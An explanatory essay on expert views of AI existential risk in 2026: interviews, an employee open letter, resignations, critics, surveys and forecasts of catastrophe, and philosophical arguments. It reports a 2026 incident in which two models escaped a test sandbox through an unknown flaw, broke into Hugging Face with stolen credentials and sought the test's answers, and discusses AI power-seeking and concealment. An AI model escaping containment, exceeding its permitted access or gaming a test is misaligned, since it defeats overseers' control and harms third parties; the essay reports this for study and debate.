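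The usual reason was that it would speed up everything else, including AI's abilities and its dangers. In 17 interviews the researchers worried that governments and the public would not keep up. Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself in this way. But in 16 interviews the researchers doubted that progress would be explosive, for example because of shortages of computing power or data. At least 11 researchers must therefore have both named the risk and expressed such doubts.

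The 25 participants are not a representative sample of the field as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through personal recommendations or by searching for papers and workshops on self-improving AI. People who think the subject is silly are less likely to write about it or spend an hour discussing it.

The interviews are more useful for showing how opinions form. All the company researchers said that their colleagues discussed these scenarios regularly, and one praised managers for encouraging it. Academics were more sceptical, and one interviewee said that raising the subject at a university meant being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company staff thought they worried more because they had watched the machines improve up close. Others gave explanations that could also be true: people already worried about the risk choose to work at such companies,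 and companies that depend on investors have an incentive to exaggerate.

### From a letter to resignations

By the summer of 2026 the companies were close to the situation described in the interviews. In June Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing most of the code going into its own software. Then OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models found an unknown software flaw, used it to reach the open internet, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face with stolen credentials. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

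On 28 July a group of 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They saw "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

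*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Andrew Trask's comparison of the letter's signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. Within a day, about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, as had 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The roughly 96 per cent of staff overall who had not signed had not necessarily refused, since many do not work on AI models.

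The signatories wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people had to slow down a "deadly race" if they were to survive. A colleague who posts as viemccoy assured his "accelerationist followers" that he opposed stopping and wanted a galaxy full of superintelligences, but thought some coordination would help. Soares complained that the wording was too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like that about the safety of a bridge, he argued, officials would close it at once, and a joint statement that opened by praising better commutes would look bad.

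In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further than the letter in a blog post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were racing because they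 believed no rival would be as responsible as they were.

Coxon was a junior researcher, and the replies from people still in the industry were more surprising. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. According to Nairobi Law Monthly, he also called the risk from existing models "low". He feared that AI would soon start to improve itself. Many headlines omitted that his forecast was about machines nobody has built.

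Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, added that the more senior the employee, the greater the concern. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprints his post with several others. Turner had argued in a 2024 essay that many of the standard arguments for AI existential risk were wrong. His post described what researchers believed, and he gave no probability of his own. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know how likely literal extinction was, though he found the pace of development terrifying.

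Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger. This is a fair complaint about a warning that reached tens of millions of readers, though Coxon did urge other researchers to call for different conditions.

### Christiano's new forecast

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and once led alignment research at OpenAI, issued the warning that week with the most detailed reasoning. He had long been one of the more hopeful people working on the danger. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) notes his longstanding belief in a gradual transition that people could make safe. But he had never thought AI harmless. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 or 20 per cent, and imagined it happening after society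 had become too dependent on AI to function without it, much as Butler had feared.

By September 2026 Christiano thought it might happen much faster, and his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that machines able to do all the work of AI researchers might set off an intelligence explosion, bringing more progress in six months than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The second is that companies train AI agents to maximise reward. Researchers had long suspected that this could teach agents to seek power and hide what they were doing, and Christiano thought the recent incidents showed that the problem was more than theoretical.

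He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and offered both figures as rough subjective beliefs. They imply that if the world gets through the first year, the risk over the following two is about 11.5 per cent, or roughly 6 per cent a year. He thinks such a loss of control could kill most people, but Hubinger's figure is for the death of everyone, so their estimates are not directly comparable.

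The speed of progress and the behaviour of real agents can explain why Christiano changed his mind, but the theoretical argument cannot, because he had known it for at least a decade. The incidents are fairly good evidence that training can produce agents that break rules to achieve a goal. They are weaker evidence that people would permanently lose control, since OpenAI was able to shut the models down.

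He announced all this as he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, where he would help to oversee safety. Some readers thought he had compromised himself, and one argued that AI companies had "captured" the field of AI safety. On 8 October Bengio gave researchers the opposite advice, urging employees who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He had told diplomats on 23 September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, that AI agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human". Joe Benton had already left Anthropic. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every company to spend too little on safety, and that he was moving to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems.

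Bengio and Christiano agreed about the danger but disagreed about where a worried researcher can do the most good. A researcher who leaves a company can speak freely but no longer sees what it is building. Five days after Bengio's appeal, Nichols (2026) reported another letter in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Its signatories also wanted companies to make security breaches public.

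### LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor

In 2024 LeCun told The Wall Street Journal that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." His main argument is that language models have no real understanding of the physical world and cannot plan as animals do. He said that nobody should worry about controlling superintelligence until there was at least a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that would build machines that understand the physical world.

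Two years later, AI models were finding previously unknown software flaws and breaking into companies. This suggests that a machine can be dangerous without the abilities LeCun considers essential to intelligence. It does not refute his claim about the physical world, because hacking does not require an understanding of that world.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who argue that governments should not rely on probabilities of extinction, offered a fuller alternative in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity, which transformed industry but took decades to do so because owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors before they gained much. They argue that a new AI method will likewise have large effects only after it has become a useful product and organisations have changed how they work.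 This takes longer where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. They conclude that people would have time to notice problems and correct them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. A machine that takes instructions too literally would fail at small jobs, they say, long before anyone put it in charge of something important. Companies can limit its access, monitor it and keep people in charge of decisions, as they do with other hazardous systems. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose treating AI like nuclear weapons, because keeping it in a few hands would concentrate power and leave everyone else less able to defend themselves. They would rather make society more resilient to attacks and accidents.

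The Hugging Face break-in is a good test of this view, and it gives both sides some evidence. OpenAI had not given its models access to the internet, but they got it through a flaw that nobody knew about. It is therefore not safe to assume that machines will have only the power that people choose to give them. But ordinary security worked, at least against these models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests.

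The argument about slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies. A hospital may take ten years to trust a new tool, but Anthropic can use its latest model to write code on the day it is ready. If AI research speeds up first, machines could become much more capable while the rest of the economy is still catching up. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would give the machines much power over the world, and the break-in alone is not enough evidence to show whether they are right.

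There is little sign that LeCun, Narayanan or Kapoor changed sides in 2026. Most of the people whose views shifted that year, such as Christiano and Pachocki, had already taken the danger seriously and now thought it was close. Some enthusiasts, such as viemccoy, were willing to prepare for a slowdown. That was the closest any of them came to changing sides, and it is far from expecting extinction.

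### Whether the industry imposed the story

Other critics ask who benefits from the fear. In October 2023 Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of promoting the idea that AI could cause human extinction in order to bring in regulation that would burden their smaller competitors. Hinton objected that he had left Google so that he could speak about the threat.

Philip Ball revived the argument three years later, after Coxon's resignation. He finds it odd that a junior researcher could start a political panic by repeating what Bostrom and others had said for years, and he thinks the public has been "groomed" to accept such claims. He says the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men who make things nobody else can understand, in which a technology so dangerous must also be very impressive. He would rather challenge this framing than argue about percentages. He cites Bender, who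 objected that news coverage after the resignation treated people in the industry as the experts.

Coxon had anticipated the charge. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that executives and senior researchers usually toned down their fears in public to sound sensible. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, said he would give up all his shares in the company for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he would still feel that way after the company went public.

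Some evidence supports the critics. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when the warnings appeared, which gave them a new reason to impress investors. Sam Altman said openly that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the July letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter also asks the government to build tools for some future slowdown, which requires very little of the signatories' employers.

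But someone marketing an AI product would hardly tell customers that the company has no plan for controlling it, as Hubinger did. Coxon and Benton gave up good jobs. Bengio has spent his career at a university and wants the companies' best researchers to walk out. The industry did not stage the July break-in either, since Hugging Face had reported it to the police before anyone there knew that it involved OpenAI.

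All this counts against the idea that the warnings are insincere, but it is a much weaker answer to Ball, who thinks the technology companies have come to believe their own myth. People can sincerely believe something because everyone at work believes it, and the interviews suggest that AI companies attract believers and encourage them to talk to one another. Coxon's account is good evidence of what his colleagues fear, but whether those fears are justified depends on arguments and incidents that outsiders can examine.

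## What surveys of AI researchers and forecasters show, 2012 to 2026

Most AI researchers have never signed a statement about extinction or resigned from a company over it, but surveys include some of their views. In three surveys between 2016 and 2023, the median researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent. When a different team asked researchers in 2024 for their greatest worry about AI, only about 3 per cent named existential risk. These results are compatible, since a researcher can see some chance of extinction and still worry more about something else. Most people invited to these surveys did not reply, and small changes in wording can change the answers considerably.

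### Four groups and one average

Michie's 1972 questionnaire had few successors for decades, and the respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey were attending a conference on global catastrophes. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a broader poll from 2012 and 2013. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied (31 per cent).

Respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then assigned probabilities, totalling 100 per cent, to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they gave the worst outcome a probability of 18 per cent.

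| Group | Replies | Response rate | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| People at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |

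The overall average depends heavily on who replied. People from the Oxford conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, gave the highest estimates and sent in 42 per cent of the replies. Weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers the average to about 12 per cent. The two groups made up mainly of working AI researchers gave much lower estimates than the other two.

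The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had stayed away too, so they wrote personally to 28 people who had not replied, and three then did. These three answers did not suggest that non-respondents expected human-level machines later than respondents did, but three is too few to settle the matter, and the check did not cover views on danger.

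### The 2023 survey and its four questions

AI Impacts avoided some of these problems by inviting people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the group's 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with one from 2016. In the summer of 2022 the group wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors at two conferences, and 738 people, or 17 per cent, took part. In October 2023 it invited authors from five conferences and a journal, offering them $50 each, and 2,778 responded, 15 per cent of the 18,459 people whose email addresses worked.

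All respondents answered a question much like Müller and Bostrom's, with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as the worst of five outcomes. The question rested on a stronger assumption than theirs, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Most respondents in 2023 also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

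| What respondents judged in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share who said at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run impact, assuming machines surpass people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome, caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

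The third median is higher than the second, even though the third outcome cannot be more probable. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, and misuse is another. The people who got the narrower question probably found the disaster easier to picture because the question named a cause.

Researchers also disagree more than the medians suggest. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports, from the same 1,321 responses, a mean of 16.2 per cent on the second question, with the middle 90 per cent of answers running from 0 to 70 per cent. If ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 per cent, their median would be 5 per cent and their mean 16.3 per cent. Four would think catastrophe very unlikely and two would think it at least as likely as not, so a headline saying that researchers see a 5 per cent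 chance of extinction would poorly describe what most of them believe.

### What changed between 2016 and 2023

Grace and colleagues asked several of the same questions in all three surveys, so readers can check whether opinions about danger, safety research and timing changed together.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
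| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year with an even chance that machines can do every task better than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with an even chance that machines can do every job better than people | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Researchers' support for safety research and their forecasts of AI progress shifted at different times. Between 2016 and 2022, support rose by 19 percentage points, while the date by which researchers expected machines to surpass people at every task moved by one year. By the autumn of 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, they expected such machines 13 years sooner than they had in 2022, but support for safety research had risen by only two more points.

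During that year, their mean estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share who gave it at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent. So researchers as a group came to think that very powerful AI was much closer without becoming more afraid of it. Hinton and Bengio, who became alarmed in the same period because AI was improving so fast, were not typical.

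Opinion was less stable than the median, which was 5 per cent in all three years. People like round numbers, so the median can stay at 5 per cent while many answers on either side of it change, as they did between 2022 and 2023. In 2019 another team surveyed authors from the same two conferences about the same five outcomes and got a median of 2 per cent for the worst one, according to Grace and colleagues. Of 2,652 people, 524 replied. Concern may have dipped and recovered, or the 2019 sample may have differed in some unrecorded way.

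Support for safety research grew although fear of extinction did not, perhaps partly because Grace and colleagues defined such research broadly. Their examples included work on existential risk, on making AI systems easier to understand, and on policies that spread the benefits of AI. A researcher who had seen unreliable systems go into use could want more of this research without expecting a catastrophe. Researchers had also become less hopeful, as the median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome halved.

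By 2023, AI researchers took one part of the argument for existential risk more seriously than before. Grace and colleagues showed some of them Stuart Russell's summary of the problem Wiener had raised, that a machine may deliver exactly what people ask for and not what they want. In 2023, 54 per cent called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. Both ratings had risen since 2016. But respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems.

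The dates need even more caution than the probabilities. A machine that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job, yet the 2023 forecasts for these two milestones were 69 years apart. The wording of the question also mattered. Researchers asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent gave answers averaging 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the chance by particular years implied an average of 34. Comparing one survey with the next is safer than relying on any single date, because these inconsistencies affect all the surveys. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given a median of 2040, but for machines that could do most jobs at least as well as a typical person.

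### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some told respondents to assume that someone would build machines that could outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Under that assumption, he argued, almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. He would have preferred to fund careful studies of each risk.

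He is right about the question on long-run impact, where the 5 per cent figure assumes that such machines exist. Someone who doubts that anyone will ever build them should put the overall risk lower. But the direct questions about extinction did not include this assumption, and their medians were 5, 10 and 5 per cent, so it does not seem to explain researchers' high figures.

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents did any careful analysis before they gave a number, and this complaint is harder to answer. The typical respondent spent about 16 minutes on the whole questionnaire, and nobody had to give reasons. Someone who thinks that extinction is unlikely but possible still has to enter a number, and may choose 5 per cent because it looks small.

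An experiment on the public suggests how much this could matter. Its organisers asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways, one of which included the odds of some rare events as examples. Those who saw the examples gave answers that were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers could be affected similarly, though perhaps less strongly because they are more used to numbers. They add that researchers who had thought more about the risk gave a median of 9 per cent, against 5 per cent for those who had thought little about it. This is evidence against the idea that estimates would fall with more thought, unless people think about the subject because they are already worried.

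Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI was supposed to wipe people out. His criticism is reasonable, but specifying a cause would not necessarily have lowered the estimates. The only question that specified one, loss of control, had the highest median estimate.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, also pointed out that AI Impacts had not invited authors from the main AI ethics conferences. She had ignored her own invitation, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69 per cent as likely to answer as invited researchers in general. But this made little difference to the results. Of the highly cited researchers who answered, 59 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome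 at 5 per cent or more, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents.

The people who did not reply are a bigger problem. About 1,560 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more, which is 8.5 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts reached. Any larger estimate requires an assumption about the 85 per cent who did not reply. Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who had and had not replied, using public information such as region, sex and citations, and found no difference that would have changed the results much, but such information is a poor guide to what someone thinks of AI risk. To avoid attracting only worried people, they had described the topic in their invitation as the future of AI progress. Only 10 per cent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people, so committed campaigners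 are unlikely to have dominated the sample.

Some researchers distrusted the survey because AI Impacts had taken money from Open Philanthropy and other donors who worry about AI. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. The data are public, so sceptics can check the calculations, but they can't learn from the data how people would have answered different questions.

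### The superforecasters' lower estimate

AI researchers know the technology but have no special record of predicting the future. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a persuasion tournament for specialists and 88 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Their forecasts included the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report the medians.

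| Group | Median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The AI experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Only 59 specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risks took part altogether, so the size of this gap is uncertain, and the confidence intervals for the AI experts and the superforecasters overlap slightly.

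Neither group is clearly more believable. Superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that are settled within a few years, such as who will win an election. That skill may not carry over to predicting human extinction, on which nobody can have a track record. But specialists in existential risk often chose their work because they already thought the danger was serious. The superforecasters had less reason to favour either answer, so their low figure is some evidence that the specialists were too pessimistic.

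These estimates leave out outcomes in which people survive but lose all power, and they stop at 2100. The AI experts' 3 per cent is therefore compatible with the 5 per cent in the surveys by Grace and colleagues, whose questions included disempowerment and mostly set no deadline.

### How 3 per cent and 5 per cent can both be right

In 2024 a team at University College London asked AI researchers about their worries instead of their forecasts. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) criticises Grace and colleagues for treating researchers as people with privileged access to the future and giving them no other way to describe their concerns. The team invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July. The response rate was 7.6 per cent, including people who started the questionnaire but didn't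 finish it. The team analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires, from about 4 per cent of the people invited.

One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 respondents' answers into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 per cent). Alignment and control made up 4.0 per cent, and existential risk 3.4 per cent, or roughly 126 people.

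The London team measured which AI risks worried researchers most, while Grace and colleagues measured how likely researchers thought extinction was. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction, and is almost certain that fake videos will disrupt the next election. She would put the probability of extinction at 5 per cent, but may well name fake videos as her greatest worry. If every researcher thought as she does, the median estimate would be 5 per cent and nobody would name existential risk as their greatest worry.

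The 2023 survey contains direct evidence that researchers hold both views. Grace and colleagues also showed respondents 11 possible problems and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked highest, with 86 per cent choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh when ranked by the share who chose "extreme". Respondents to the survey that produced the 5 per cent median were therefore more concerned about everyday harms than about catastrophe, much as respondents to the London survey were a year later.

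Researchers can be optimistic about AI and still see a danger of extinction. In the London survey, 54 per cent thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9 per cent thought the reverse, according to Tech Brew (2025). In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought very powerful AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5 per cent or more.

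The figure of 3 per cent also depends on how the team divided the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. The team put answers about systems that do not share our interests under "alignment and control", and others under "advanced AI" (2.0 per cent), "safety" (1.6 per cent) or "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent). Together with the original 3 per cent, these categories make up at most 12 per cent of answers, and probably less, because one answer could count in up to three of them. That is more than any single category, but combining categories raises the totals for other worries too. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some kind of harmful or careless use.

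O'Donovan and colleagues' question does not fully support their conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. In their survey, 51 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. People who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but only 5 per cent of them did. Most of them apparently expected a very unusual technology but worried more about something else.

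Some of the gap between the two surveys may come from who took part. Grace and colleagues invited only authors from leading AI conferences and a journal, whereas the London team also invited social scientists who study AI and researchers in other fields who use it. As Tech Brew notes, the London team collected its responses before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The responses therefore cannot show what has worried researchers most since AI agents broke into companies in 2026.

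### Researchers who had not heard the argument

Field surveyed 111 AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading conference, and about 10 per cent replied. Of the respondents, 77 per cent (78 in his summary) thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have held both views. They presumably thought the danger was real enough to deserve attention but smaller than public warnings suggested.

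Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. Critics of the argument for existential risk most often reject this step, so many researchers may have accepted or dismissed the argument without knowing its central claim. They may still have met the idea under another name, and about half agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

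Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity would account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. The cause could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from an AI safety fellowship that also paid for the study.

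He tested the effect of reading directly by giving each participant one of four short texts, including an extract from Russell, an extract from Joy's essay and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Participants then rated the same statements as before. None of the texts changed their opinions much. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, especially on people who may have held their views for years, but the result suggests that explaining the argument would not be enough to win over most sceptics.

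### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public several times a year. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

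| If AI progress by 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Such a catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people, but not necessarily everyone, so these figures are not estimates of extinction. They are also conditional. An expert who considered only these two worlds, and gave the rapid one a 30 per cent chance, would put the overall risk by 2100 at 4.4 per cent (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2). Giving it an 80 per cent chance would raise the total to 8.4 per cent. Two people who agree about how dangerous powerful AI would be can therefore give quite different totals because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

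In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether harm would reach such a scale. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

The median superforecaster on the panel gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62 per cent for the experts and 35 per cent for the public. If superforecasters in 2022 thought the same way, they gave extinction a low probability because they doubted that a serious AI accident could grow into the end of humanity, not because they thought serious accidents were unlikely.

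People who work on existential risk gave much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of a private meeting for leaders in that field asked them to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who allowed their answers to be published, the median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. Answers ranged from 5 per cent, which was the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, to 95 per cent.

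The outcome asked about was almost the same as in the 2023 survey, so the wording explains little of the difference. The makeup of the group explains much more, because few people would spend their careers on a danger they thought remote, and the organisers chose whom to invite. Some of the 59 thought disempowerment much more likely than extinction, and one put extinction below 10 per cent. On average, the group slightly favoured spending less of their field's effort on AI systems that seize power for themselves, while nearly three-quarters wanted more effort on people who use AI to seize power.

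In November 2026, Kauk put the second of the 2023 questions to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk thinks the models probably repeated what people had already written, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the answers are not a new set of independent opinions. Anyone who asks a chatbot about the risk may think that experts agree on about 10 per cent, when they disagree widely.

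Researchers may also have changed their minds about how fast AI should advance. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked researchers which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose a slower pace, 27 per cent the current one and 39 per cent a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

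If the two surveys reached similar people, support for a slower pace grew by at least 15 percentage points in three years. That would fit the alarm many researchers expressed in public in 2026. But the 2023 survey did not offer stopping as an answer, and its question was about AI in general rather than the most advanced systems. People may want to restrain a few companies without wanting the whole field to slow down, so some of the apparent change could come from the difference in questions.

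## Philosophers, security experts and governments

AI researchers are no longer the only experts who argue about existential risk. Philosophers debate it in ordinary academic journals, and by late 2026 the British prime minister and the UN secretary-general were calling for international agreement on controlling AI. But American security experts surveyed that year worried more about adversaries misusing AI than about people gradually handing power to it, and most of the measures governments have agreed to are voluntary.

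### What philosophers dispute

When Chalmers analysed the intelligence explosion in 2010, most of the discussion still took place outside universities. Academic philosophers have since developed both sides of the argument. For example, the journal *Philosophy of AI* published *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and colleagues, and then their replies to critics.

Cappelen and colleagues list four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban AI research. If AI did become that powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each had an even chance of saving us once those before it had failed, the probability of destruction would be one in 16, or about 6 per cent. If each had a 90 per cent chance, the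 probability would be one in 10,000.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) give a cautious defence of the concern in *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, a review in the journal *Philosophy Compass*. They describe three ways AI systems that sought power could get it. The systems might be far better than people at useful tasks such as persuasion or weapons design. They might be no smarter than people but very numerous, because software is easy to copy. Or people might hand power to them, as an army might let AI control its drones.

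The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would also be able to reflect on its goals, and so might abandon a senseless one. Bales and his co-authors reply that some people have threatened large parts of humanity without abandoning their goals. They are more sympathetic to the complaint that writers on the danger discuss all possible goals when they should consider the ones future systems will actually have. They aim to show that the danger is plausible, and call the main questions "unsettled".

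*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes the premise that machines will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad points out that a 1960 model of world population followed the same kind of curve and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

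He expects AI to slow down too, partly because good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s drug companies produced more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they produced fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry increased its research effort 18-fold.

Another reason is that bottlenecks limit how much a faster machine can speed up research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 for thinking and writing code and 10 for waiting while experiments run. A machine that did the thinking and coding instantly would make the project only ten times as fast. Thorstad also doubts that more computing power brings a proportionate gain in intelligence. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but hardly anyone would say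 that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

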